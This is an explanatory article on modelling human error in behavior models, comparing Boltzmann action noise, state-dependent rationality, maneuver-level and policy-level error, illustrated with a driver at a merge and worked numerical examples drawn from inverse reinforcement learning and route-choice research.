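# Where to place human error in models of behavior: states, actions, maneuvers or whole policies

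## What does it mean to model a person's errors, and where can they be placed?

A model of human behavior predicts what a person will do in a given situation. Many such models in robotics, economics and machine learning assume that people pursue aims, then add an error model, which describes how people fall short of the best way to reach them. Researchers attach the error to the single act, the situation in which the person acts, the stretch of behavior under way, or the person's whole way of behaving. Depending on this choice, the same slip at one junction can lead to quite different forecasts of what the person will do at the next.

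### A driver, a straight road and a merge

Suppose a driver faces two kinds of decision. On a straight road, she can keep a steady speed or brake for no reason. At a merge, she can wait for a large gap in the traffic or cut into a small one. In each case, the first option is right and the second is wrong.

A *state* is the situation of the environment when the person acts. The driver has two states, "on the straight road" and "at the merge", and can choose between two *actions* in each. Working models describe states in more detail. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, uses the position, speed, acceleration and length of four vehicles: the driver's own car, the car ahead of it, and the cars at either end of the gap in the next lane. The driver in that model still has only two actions, cutting in or staying. The basic models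 include only the situation on the road and leave out the driver's internal state, such as tiredness or a wandering mind.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state. For example, a driver's policy might be to always hold steady on the straight and to wait at nine merges in ten. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, such as the driver's trip to work this morning. The policy also covers merges that the driver did not meet on that trip.

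*Reward* is a number for how good each step is by the person's own lights, and *long-run value* is the reward that she can expect from an action together with everything that follows it. The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose that cutting in saves time worth 3 points at once, but one time in ten leads to a scrape that costs 50. The long-run value of cutting in is then 3 − 5 = −2, against 0 for waiting, so the *value gap* at the merge is 2. Let needless braking on the straight road cost 1 point, a value gap of 1. (The figures are inventions, and many models also discount later rewards, which this example does not.)

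The outcome of an action depends on how well the person acts later, and modelers make different assumptions about this. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), compute the value of each action as if the person acted optimally from the next step on. Chan, Critch and Dragan's noisy-choice model, in *Human irrationality* (2021), assumes that later choices are noisy too and computes the values accordingly. For the driver, both methods give the same gaps in value between the two actions, because both actions lead to the same road.

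### What such a model is for

The simplest use of an error model is prediction. Song used recorded traffic from German highways to predict whether a driver alongside a gap of between 1 and 4.5 seconds would cut in or stay. The model learned the drivers' rewards from the data and treated both drivers as making noisy choices. Its best versions were right more than 75% of the time, but that figure is inflated because cut-ins are rare. No version had a precision (the share of predicted cut-ins that actually happened) above 51%, and none caught more than 49% of the real cut-ins. An earlier model of the same family, with rewards fixed in advance from physics, had a precision of 4.4%.

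Language models can also simulate a driver without an explicit reward or error term. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) tests OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a simplified merge. Both models, like people, went first more often when they were projected to arrive further ahead. For the same projected lead, people were less likely to go first as their speed advantage grew, but neither model matched this pattern.

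An assistant needs the error model to decide when to step in. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), an AI estimates a person's current beliefs and mental limits while the person works, and can refresh a fading memory with a hint. The AI's reward is the person's task reward minus a penalty for each intervention. If the driver errs at 12% of merges and loses 2 points each time, a warning that always worked would save her 0.24 points per merge on average. If the penalty for interrupting is larger than that, the assistant does better not to warn her.

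The third use is inferring what the person wants. An observer who sees the driver cut in can conclude that she made a mistake, or that she is in a hurry and cares a lot about saving three seconds. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the inference of a person's reward from behavior, uses the error model to weigh these explanations. Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases and found that an observer who treated a biased person as merely noisy could end up with a worse estimate of the reward than it started with. With the right model of the bias, the observer could often learn more than it would from a perfectly rational person. In their merging example, a farsighted driver behaves the same way whether she likes high or low speeds, while a shortsighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right, which reveals her preference.

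Chatbot training relies on the same kind of inference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a program infers a reward from their preferences. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that the usual procedure assumes that people are equally reliable in every comparison.

### Boltzmann rationality with two actions

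The most common error model is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better options are exponentially more likely. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its long-run value), where β is the *rationality coefficient*. With one right and one wrong action, dividing through by the term for the wrong action leaves

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × value gap)).

The probability of the right action has the same form with a minus sign in front of β, and that is how Horter and colleagues write it for pairs of answers. Applied to the driver, the formula gives these error rates:

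| β | Straight road (value gap 1) | Merge (value gap 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.005% |

At β = 0 she is equally likely to choose the right or wrong action, whatever the stakes. At β = 1 she favors the right action, and does so more strongly when the wrong one has worse consequences. At β = 5 she errs in about one merge in 22,000, and as β grows without limit, her error rate approaches zero. The wrong action is never more likely than the right one when β is 0 or greater.

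The value β = 1 has meaning only once the units of reward are fixed. If we count the driver's points in tenths, the gap at the merge becomes 20 instead of 2, and β = 0.1 gives the same 12%. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, states the general result that choices identify only the product of β and the reward scale. Even so, β = 1 serves as a default. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses it as the baseline for judging a fitted coefficient.

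The coefficient β also determines how much an observer learns from a single action. Suppose a hurried driver gains 2 points by cutting in, while our careful driver loses 2. At β = 1, the careful driver cuts in 12% of the time and the hurried one 88%, so seeing one cut-in multiplies the odds that the driver is hurried by about 7. At β = 5 it multiplies them by about 22,000, and at β = 0 it does not change them. An observer who sets β too high will therefore treat a lapse as strong evidence of a preference.

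### Where the formula comes from

The idea began in psychology, where the early models of Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959) treated choice as intrinsically probabilistic, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). McFadden, an economist, treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. On his reading, a driver who cuts in may have made no error. She may be late for a train, and she will cut in every morning if she is always late. A fitted β can therefore reflect what the analyst does not know as well as the person's carelessness.

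McFadden tested the approach on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's new rail system, before it opened. His team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden admits in Access Magazine that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that a model describes individuals correctly.

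Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning later adopted the formula. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) addressed how to infer a reward from optimal behavior. Ramachandran and Amir dropped the requirement that the person be infallible and gave each action a probability that rises exponentially with its long-run value. Their model includes a parameter for the observer's confidence in the person's ability, which plays the same role as β.

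Several arguments support the exponential form. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it for a person who settles for a good enough result. Of all the choice distributions that reach a given expected reward, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. The lower the person's standard, the lower the β. Pitis derives the form from consistency conditions, chiefly that the odds between two actions must not depend on which others are available. His proof needs at least three actions. With only two, any increasing function of the value gap would satisfy the condition on odds, so for our driver the exact curve is a convention. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges the model's advantages but calls for richer accounts of bounded rationality.

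### Four places for the error

With *action noise*, the driver has a new chance of error each time she acts, and the same β applies on every road. Boltzmann models over whole trajectories are also in this category. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show that in such a model the next action depends on the current state but not on anything the person did before.

The error can instead depend on the state. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) proposes making the coefficient a function of the state, β(s), so the driver can be reliable on the straight road and erratic at the merge.

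A *maneuver* is a stretch of behavior with its own aim, start and end. A model that places error at this level treats a whole merge, from the first glance in the mirror to settling in the new lane, as one unit. It can then represent a driver who merges well but overtakes poorly, even where the two maneuvers pass through similar positions on the road.

Finally, a model can place the error in the policy. It picks the driver's way of driving at random once, and her later deviations follow from it. Laidlaw and Dragan's model does this with a probability distribution over whole policies.

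### How often, in which direction, and does it repeat?

"She makes mistakes at merges" runs together three separate facts about the driver.

One property of a driver's errors is how often she makes them in a given state. Under action noise, a single β and the value gaps between actions determine this rate in every state. A driver might brake needlessly on one straight stretch in a hundred, where the value gap is 1, and botch one merge in five, where the gap is 2. No single β fits both rates, because the straight road needs a β of about 4.6 and the merge needs one of about 0.7.

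Boltzmann noise also leaves out the direction of the error. Suppose the driver has a second wrong action at the merge, stopping dead at the end of the ramp, which also loses 2 points. At β = 1, the Boltzmann driver cuts in about 11% of the time and stops about 11% of the time. A timid driver would nearly always err by stopping and a pushy one by cutting in, but the formula makes the two errors equally likely because it depends only on how many points each action loses. A model can produce errors in one direction by distorting how the driver calculates value, which is how Chan and colleagues represent many biases. If our driver counts only the immediate reward, cutting in is worth 3 points to her and waiting is worth nothing, so she cuts in at every merge, even without noise.

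The last question is whether the error repeats at the next visit. Suppose drivers in two towns botch 12% of merges. In one town, every driver has a 12% chance of error at each merge, while in the other, 12% of drivers botch every merge and the rest never do. A roadside count gives the same error rate in both, but watching each driver merge twice tells the towns apart. If errors are independent with probability p, a driver acts differently on the two occasions with probability 2p(1 − p), here 21%. If errors are fixed habits, that probability is zero.

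Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, ran this test on 65 students choosing between two slot machines. Unknown to the students, each choice came up twice, several minutes apart. They chose differently the second time less often than independent noise would imply, but far more often than fixed habits would. Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability came from a repeatable response to what was on the screen, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. The other 86% is an upper limit on true randomness, because some of it may have had regular causes that the experiment did not record, such as where a student was looking. Not all of the variability was error, since trying the machine with the lower average can be sensible when several choices remain. A model that allows only fresh noise, or only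 fixed habits, would have misdescribed these students.

Each placement, in its plain form and with no negative β, can express some of these facts:

| Error attached to | How often? | In which direction? | Does it repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Only as the value gap dictates | Only toward cheaper errors | No |
| State | A separate rate for each state | Only toward cheaper errors | The rate does, the particular error does not |
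| Maneuver | A separate rate for each kind of maneuver | Only if the model adds a bias | Within one maneuver; beyond it, only the rate |
| Policy | Any rate in any state | Any direction | Yes |

The state and policy rows are easy to confuse because both can describe a driver who is bad at merges. If the error is placed in the state, as a low β at the merge, the model predicts that she is slightly more likely to wait than to cut in on her next visit, and yesterday's cut-in does not change that prediction. If the error lies in her policy, yesterday's cut-in is evidence that she is someone who cuts in, so the predicted probability that she will do it again today rises.

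## What does noise on single actions explain, and what does it miss?

Action noise treats every choice as an independent random draw, with the same noise setting in all states. Modelers use several forms of it, which predict different mistakes. We can compare them by changing the driver's stakes. The straight road is now busy, so braking for no reason loses 4 points, while the merge is now easy, so cutting in loses only 1.

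### The forms of action noise

In the simplest form, the driver takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random among all n actions, so each wrong action has probability ε/n. With two actions and ε = 10%, she errs in 5% of her decisions both on the busy road and at the merge, because the error rate doesn't depend on the stakes.

The Boltzmann rule, which many papers call a *softmax*, does respond to the stakes. For any number of actions it reads

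P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in state s and the sum runs over all actions b. A close relative adds random noise to the value of each option and lets the person take whichever looks best. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, as in a model that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes, the chance of error is Φ(−value gap / (√2 σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

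| Form of noise | Busy road (value gap 4) | Merge (value gap 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice in 10% of decisions | 5% | 5% |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 1.8% | 26.9% |
| Bell-curve noise on values, σ = 1.15 | 0.7% | 26.9% |
| Softmax, β = 1, plus random choice in 2% of decisions | 2.8% | 27.4% |

With this value of σ, the bell-curve model matches the softmax at the merge, but the two differ by a factor of more than two on the busy road. Data from close choices alone would therefore not be enough to distinguish them.

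*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a mixture like the one in the last row to describe the choices of language models in a game. The random part hardly changes the prediction at the merge, but it sets a minimum error rate. If a mistake costs 10 points, the softmax with β = 1 predicts one error in about 22,000 decisions, while the mixture predicts one in 100. For estimating how often drivers crash, the 2% chance of acting randomly therefore matters more than the exact β.

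Steering angles and pedal pressures vary continuously, so they need a different model. The usual one is x = t + e, where t is the action the driver intends, x is the action she carries out, and e is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Under this model, she can choose the best action and still end up in the wrong place because she doesn't carry it out exactly.

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, apply the softmax to continuous actions instead. Their driver chooses a speed and a distance at which to cut in, and has separate rationality coefficients for distance, time to collision and progress, any of which can be negative. A driver with negative coefficients for distance and time to collision and a positive one for progress cuts in fast and close. This gives errors a direction, but the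 coefficients then look a lot like the driver's preferences.

### One β, two error rates

In the softmax row of the table, the driver errs about fifteen times as often at the merge as on the busy road, even though β is 1 and she is equally careful in both places. The actions differ less in value at the merge, so the same noise leads her to choose the worse one more often. Different error rates in different states are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that β varies.

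To test whether it does, we can turn the formula around:

β = ln((1 − error rate) / error rate) / value gap.

Under the softmax model, an error rate of 1.8% on the busy road, where the value gap is 4, gives β = 1, and so does an error rate of 26.9% at the merge, where the gap is 1. The data would support a state-dependent error level only if the two estimates of β differed. This test requires value gaps estimated from something other than the errors, and it assumes that the softmax is the right form. Under random mixing, the same error rates would require ε = 3.6% on the busy road and 53.8% at the merge, which would suggest that the error level does depend on the state.

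### Noise on whole trajectories

Researchers also apply the exponential rule to a whole run at once, so that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(β × its total reward). One mistake is still no guide to the next, as a trip with one decision on the busy road and one at the merge shows. At β = 1, the four possible trajectories have these weights:

| On the busy road | At the merge | Total reward | Weight |
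|---|---|---|---|
| Holds steady | Waits | 0 | 1 |
| Holds steady | Cuts in | −1 | 0.368 |
| Brakes | Waits | −4 | 0.0183 |
| Brakes | Cuts in | −5 | 0.0067 |

The chance that she then cuts in is 26.9% whether she held steady (0.368 / 1.368) or braked (0.0067 / 0.0250).

The general reason is that the exponential of a sum is a product. Every trajectory that shares the driver's past contains the same factor for the rewards she has already collected, and that factor cancels when we compare her options. Write Z(s) for the sum of exp(β × remaining reward) over all ways of continuing from state s. If action a earns reward r and leads to state s′, then

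P(a | s, everything before) = exp(β r) × Z(s′) / Z(s).

Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the past. The driver behaves as if she followed one fixed stochastic policy, which Laidlaw and Dragan identify as the maximum-entropy policy. (In a run of fixed length, Z also depends on the number of steps left. Where chance helps decide the next state, the model has to average over the outcomes, or it would let the driver choose her luck.)

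This policy can differ from a softmax over ordinary long-run values, because it also depends on how many routes each action leads to. Suppose a left turn leads to one way home and a right turn leads to two, all equally quick. The three trajectories are equally likely, so the driver turns right two times in three, whatever β is. Under a softmax over long-run values, she would turn left and right equally often.

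### Slips of the hand

Fresh noise is most plausible when a person knows what to do but the body carries it out imprecisely. Even then, a single σ for all movements is too simple. Hamilton, Jones and Wolpert (2004) describe noise in muscle force whose standard deviation grows in proportion to the average force. If the proportion were 10%, a driver who meant to turn the wheel by 5 degrees would typically miss by half a degree, and one who meant to turn it by 50 degrees would typically miss by 5. Fast movements need strong commands, so they are less accurate. According to one influential theory, the nervous system plans smooth movements because they limit the effects of this noise.

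Researchers dispute the cause of the variability. Hamilton and her co-authors trace it to the way nerve cells recruit and fire muscle fibers. *Force variability is mostly not motor noise* (Nagamori, Laine and colleagues, 2021) finds that the proposed mechanisms explain neither most of the variability in force nor its growth with effort. Error can still grow with the size of a movement, but this result weakens the case for treating it as pure noise in the muscles. The errors are also correlated over time. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026), which draws on earlier motor research to imitate people steering robots by remote control, describes a slow drift that people interrupt with brief corrections, mostly near the end of a movement. A model that draws an independent error at each video frame would produce jitter instead.

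An observer usually sees only where the car went, and has to work out whether the driver chose badly or steered badly. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024), in *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains*, separate the two with a model of darts. The thrower picks a target t by a softmax, and the dart lands at x with bell-curve error around it:

P(x) = Σ P(t) × φ(x; t, σ), with P(t) proportional to exp(β V(t, σ)).

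Here φ is the bell curve, the sum runs over all targets, and V(t, σ) is the average score from aiming at t with an error of size σ. Because V depends on σ, the best target depends on the thrower's steadiness. Similarly, a driver with shaky steering is right to keep further from a truck, and an observer who ignored her steering could mistake this for timidity.

A dart can land in a poor spot because the player chose a bad target or threw badly, so estimating one skill alone requires an assumption about the other. In simulations with very poor decision-makers, the method that estimated both skills jointly came close to the true σ within 1,000 throws. The methods that assumed near-perfect choices did not, and neither did one that estimated both skills but kept a separate probability distribution for each.

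The joint method assumes that execution error averages zero, is the same for every target and never changes. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, let the error be wider in one direction than another and change over time. Their new method did much better in simulated darts, although its estimates kept getting worse while a thrower's skill changed gradually. On real baseball pitches, the two methods give very different estimates. If Jacob deGrom aimed his fastball at the middle of the strike zone, the joint method estimates that 54% of pitches would land inside the zone, and the new method estimates 98%. The right figure is unknown because nobody recorded where he was aiming.

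In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight college players to choose the spots they thought best to aim for. An assistant marked these with tape, and the players hit 567 serves at them. In 57 of 64 combinations of player, target and first or second serve, the center of the player's serves was farther from the lines than the tape was. The gap was largest on second serves, where a miss loses the point, even though the players had said they would keep the same targets for both serves. They probably aimed more cautiously than they said, and their actual serves were closer to the estimated optimum than their stated targets were. So even a stated target is an unreliable baseline for measuring execution error.

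### Mistakes with no memory

Suppose the driver cuts in at the same easy merge ten mornings in a row. With β = 1 and the reward fixed, the softmax gives this a probability of about two in a million and still predicts a 26.9% chance of a cut-in on the eleventh morning. An observer who is free to adjust β will lower it, but even at β = 0 the prediction only reaches 50%. Laidlaw and Dragan found that this kind of model predicted people no better than chance in a cooperative cooking game.

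Treating errors as independent also makes the modeled drivers too similar. Over 100 such merges, nearly all drivers with β = 1 would make between 18 and 36 mistakes. Since β is constant, a learner is also as likely to make a mistake at her hundredth merge as at her first. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) accounts for learning by keeping β fixed and letting the learner's estimates of the action values approach the true ones.

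Some recent models keep the softmax but let errors be correlated across actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* lets each choice depend on the previous action, but not directly on earlier ones. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests that a robot could model a person as switching between a habitual default policy and a softmax. A habit can repeat the same mistake indefinitely, but the modeler has to specify the habit.

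### The yellow light

Attitudes to risk also cause errors in a consistent direction. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Stopping meant a fine for bringing the car back late. Accelerating meant a $500 ticket if the light turned red, which happened 95% of the time in one version and 5% in the other. The researchers also varied how much people knew about these odds and whether they had to answer within 8 seconds.

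They compared a softmax over expected reward with one over the distorted values of *cumulative prospect theory*, a model of risky choice from behavioral economics. That theory bends the rewards, so that losses can loom larger than gains, and it bends the probabilities with a function such as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.7, a 5% chance counts as about 11%. Suppose the late fine is $40 (an invented figure). Accelerating at a 5% risk costs $25 on average, so it is the better choice. But to a person who weighs the risk at 11%, accelerating seems to cost about $54, so she stops. The plain softmax can never give stopping more than a 50% chance here.

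Most participants stopped in both versions, although stopping was the worse choice when the light rarely turned red. The risk-aware model and the plain softmax predicted equally well at the 95% risk, but the risk-aware model fitted much better at 5%. Over all conditions, the logarithm of the mismatch between predicted and actual choices was −5.7 for the risk-aware model and −3.3 for the plain softmax (lower is better). When one option was far better than the other, people chose it in 93% of trials, as a softmax would predict.

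These numbers make the fit look like stronger evidence than it is. The risk-aware model has five extra parameters, and the study seems to have scored both models on the same choices it used to fit them. The significance tests also appear to compare 30 sampled sets of parameters rather than 30 people, so they provide little evidence about other drivers.

A follow-up with mazes is more convincing, because Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to each of 17 players in one game and tested them on another. The risk-aware model again predicted better. Its advantage came from people who sometimes took too much risk and sometimes too little. Twelve of the 17 gave up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 points on average, and 15 turned down a better bet to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10.

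In another of their experiments, ten people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 but fell 80% of the time, for an average of 21. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. This mistake lost them only one point on average, but when the robot's model predicted that they would prefer the unstable tower, the arm kept reaching for the cups they wanted. With the risk-aware model, the teams finished sooner and the arm traveled less. The direction of a small error can therefore matter more to a partner than the loss matters to the person who makes it.

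A wrong model of the person does not always do such harm. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot car that had to merge in front of another driver. The car assumed that this driver was optimizing a reward, and the assumption often remained useful when the simulated driver violated it. This was partly because the car planned only a few steps ahead and then replanned, so some of its wrong predictions still led to good maneuvers.

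## How does an error level that varies by state work, and why was it proposed?

When no single β fits the driver's error rates both on the straight road and at the merge, a modeler can let β depend on where the driver is. Lerner developed this idea at Berkeley in 2024, advised by Laidlaw and Dragan, who place the error in the policy instead. The motivation was robots that work alongside people, because simple planning algorithms often overestimate how rational a human partner will be. People expect less of a colleague when the task is hard or the colleague seems uncomfortable with it.

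### Why states?

Lerner admits that states are not the obvious choice. Modelers often prefer to describe a person's skill at a maneuver, and some tasks require modeling how the person's attention, knowledge and mood change. Lerner recommends investigating all of these options and says only that states seem "initially the most promising".

One reason to let the error level vary by state is that the state is often the best available sign that a task has become noisy or unfamiliar. This is plausible for noise, because sensors can record heavy rain, dense traffic or a short ramp, and any of these might make a driver less reliable. It is less convincing for unfamiliarity. The same ramp is routine for a commuter and new to a visitor, even if their cars have identical positions and speeds. To account for this difference, the modeler has to fit a separate β(s) for each person, as Lerner does, or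 include in the state how often the person has been there.

States also partly reveal the maneuver, since people reach some states only on the way to a particular goal. A car halfway across a lane marking is almost certainly changing lanes, so a low β in that state has much the same effect as a low β for lane changes. A car close behind a truck is more ambiguous, because its driver may be about to overtake or content to follow.

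Lerner grants that describing error over whole trajectories could express more, but objects that computing with such a description is usually intractable. A trip with 40 two-way decisions has about a trillion possible trajectories, and nobody could estimate a separate error level for each. This is a good argument against letting error depend on the past in arbitrary ways, but a weaker one against including a little history, because a modeler can add a recent event to the state. For example, recording whether the driver had a near miss in the last minute only doubles the number of states.

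Lerner says that actions could in principle hold the relevant information but rarely do in practice. That seems right for the driver's choices, since whether cutting in is a mistake depends on the gap. It fits bodily slips less well, because if the error in a movement grows with the force behind it, as Hamilton and her co-authors describe, the size of the action matters as well as the situation.

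The last reason is computational. Lerner expects many conventional methods to carry over, because recorded behavior is already a list of states and the usual models add up costs state by state. Whether they do depends on where β(s) enters the formula.

### The derivation

The starting point is the distribution over whole trajectories that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced in 2008. Lerner writes it in terms of cost, which is reward with the sign reversed:

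P(trajectory) = exp(−β Σ c(s)) / Z.

The sum is over the states the person visits, c(s) is the cost of visiting state s, and Z makes the probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1.

Modelers usually describe each state by a list of numbers called *features*, φ(s), and make the cost a weighted sum of them, c(s) = θRᵀφ(s). Lerner treats the rationality coefficient in the same way, with its own list of weights, so that β(s) = θβᵀφ(s), and moves it inside the sum. Each visit to a state then contributes

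β(s) c(s) = θβᵀ φ(s) φ(s)ᵀ θR.

The middle part, φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ, is the *outer product* of the features, a square table containing the product of every pair of them. Adding up these tables along the trajectory gives a single table, Φ, and the model becomes

P(trajectory) = exp(−θβᵀ Φ θR) / Z.

As an example, give each state two features: the number 1, and a traffic score that is 0 on the straight road and 1 at the merge. With θβ = (2, −1.5), the driver's β is 2 on the straight road and 0.5 at the merge. With θR = (1, 1), a visit to the straight road costs 1 and a visit to the merge costs 2. For a trip with three stretches of straight road and one merge,

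Φ = [4 1; 1 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The 4 counts all the states and each 1 counts the merge. The exponent is then −7, the same as we get by adding up the scaled costs directly: 3 × (2 × 1) + 0.5 × 2 = 7.

The table Φ does not depend on the weights, so a program can compute it once for each recorded trip and reuse it for every set of weights it tries. Predicting behavior is no harder than before, because β(s)c(s) is a new cost for each state, and the standard algorithms work with any such cost.

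This model is harder to fit than one with a fixed β. When β is fixed, the log-likelihood is a concave function of the cost weights, so an uphill search cannot get stuck on a lower peak. That guarantee no longer holds when the weights that determine β are also unknown, because the exponent contains the product of the two sets of weights. Lerner attempts an exact solution in an appendix but acknowledges that it mistakenly leaves out Z.

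The formula also allows β(s) to become negative. In the example, a merge in very heavy traffic with a score of 2 would have β = 2 − 3 = −1, and the driver would then be drawn to high-cost states. This merge has a cost of 3, so each visit would multiply a trajectory's weight by e³, or about 20. If she could return to it through low-cost states, longer trips would receive ever more weight, and Z would be infinite. A modeler can prevent this by setting β(s) = exp(θβᵀφ(s)), which is always positive, but can then no longer use the compact formula with Φ.

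### One small test

Lerner tested the model only on artificial agents that followed it exactly as they moved around a *gridworld*, a simple map of squares. The test was whether an observer could recover the agents' weights from their paths. The method identified the true weights, θR = (0, 1) and θβ = (1, 100), from a discrete set of candidates. Lerner describes this as working fairly well but did not compile rigorous results.

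A test of this kind checks the mathematics and the program, but it provides no evidence about people because the model generated the data. The table Φ is symmetric, so exchanging θβ and θR leaves every probability unchanged. Even for artificial agents, the paths of a single agent can therefore identify the right pair only if something else, such as the choice of candidates, rules out the exchanged pair.

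The planned experiments would have been more informative. In one, Lerner intended to use recordings of 88 people playing the cooking game Overcooked in eight settings, with up to eight runs per person, to compare how well the new model, a plain Boltzmann model and Laidlaw and Dragan's model predicted the players' next actions. Another would have tried to infer a person's goal from the first quarter, half or three quarters of a path. None of these experiments produced results, according to the paper.

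### Two models that share a name

In Lerner's formula, β(s) rescales the cost of visiting state s. We can call this the *trajectory form*. But "β varies by state" suggests another model, in which β(s) determines how reliably the person chooses while she is in s:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β(s) Q(s, a)).

This is the *local form*, the softmax with β(s) in place of β. The two forms often agree when β is the same in every state, but they can give opposite predictions when it varies.

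Suppose the driver comes to a junction where β = 5. One road from it costs 2 and the other costs 1, and β = 0.5 on both. In the trajectory form, the cost of the junction itself is part of both trajectories and cancels. The difference between the roads is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, so she takes the worse road with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or 37.8%. In the local form, the β at the junction applies to the true difference in cost, which gives 1 / (1 + exp(5)), or 0.7%. Exchanging the values of β exchanges the predictions:

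| β at the junction | β on both roads | Worse road, trajectory form | Worse road, local form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.7% | 37.8% |

The trajectory form describes a driver who underestimates the costs of certain roads, perhaps because she forgets how slow they are, whereas the local form describes one who knows the costs but chooses carelessly at certain junctions.

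The local form, in which β varies by state, can describe the driver who is reliable on the straight road and erratic at the merge. If β is 2 on the straight road and 0.5 at the merge, and the wrong action loses 2 points in both places, she errs in 1.8% of her decisions on the straight road and 26.9% at the merge.

In the trajectory form, her error rate depends on where her mistakes lose her points. If she loses the 2 points on the ordinary road that follows, where β is 2, she errs 1.8% of the time in both places. The low β at the merge has no effect on how often she errs there. To raise that error rate, the modeler would have to lower β on the road afterwards, which would also change every other decision that leads to that road. Lerner's first argument, that states show where a task becomes noisy or unfamiliar, therefore supports the local form better than it supports the formula in the paper.

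The trajectory form makes more sense as a model of neglect. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use a close relative of it, with a separate coefficient for each feature instead of each state:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ).

Here φᵢ is the total of feature i along the trajectory, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ, which cannot be negative, is how consistently she attends to it. In one example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances, although she wants to keep the coffee away from it. In this case, undercounting is the error the model should represent. A low βᵢ and a low θᵢ have the same effect on her movements, so the robot names the features it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

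### The local form on real roads

Transport researchers had fitted an error level that varies by state to real drivers almost a decade before Lerner's paper. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, treat a route as a series of decisions about which road to take next. The state is the stretch of road the driver is on, and each stretch has its own noise scale, which corresponds to 1/β(s). They could not estimate a separate scale for each of the more than 7,000 stretches in the network, so they made it depend on three features: travel time, a measure of expected traffic, and the number of roads leading out. An exponential function keeps the scale positive.

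This version loses some of the usual computational shortcuts. Let V(s) be the value of continuing from s to the destination, and r the reward for moving from s to the next stretch, s′. With one β, the modeler can define z(s) = exp(β V(s)), and the values then satisfy

z(s) = Σ exp(β r) z(s′).

These are linear equations, which a computer solves quickly. If β varies, the definition becomes z(s) = exp(β(s) V(s)), and the equations become

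z(s) = Σ exp(β(s) r) z(s′)^(β(s)/β(s′)).

The exponent makes the equations for the values nonlinear, so Mai and colleagues solve them by repeated approximation. This took about 100 rounds starting from the solution with one β, and about 200 from a cruder starting point. With one β, the values of the places along a route cancel, so the route's probability depends only on its total reward and the value at the start. When β varies, the values don't cancel, so the probability takes longer to compute.

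Later progress on the model with one β has not carried over either. Tran, Mai and Ha (2025), in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, turned the fitting problem into a convex one, in which any solution a program finds is the best overall. They compared this method with the standard algorithm on 20 artificial road networks with loops. The standard algorithm often broke down, succeeding in only 2.5% of runs on one network, and the convex method succeeded more often on 19 of the 20. But Tran and colleagues note that their method does not extend straightforwardly to the model with varying noise, which is not convex. Lerner's computational argument thus holds for predictions from the trajectory form, but only in part for the local form.

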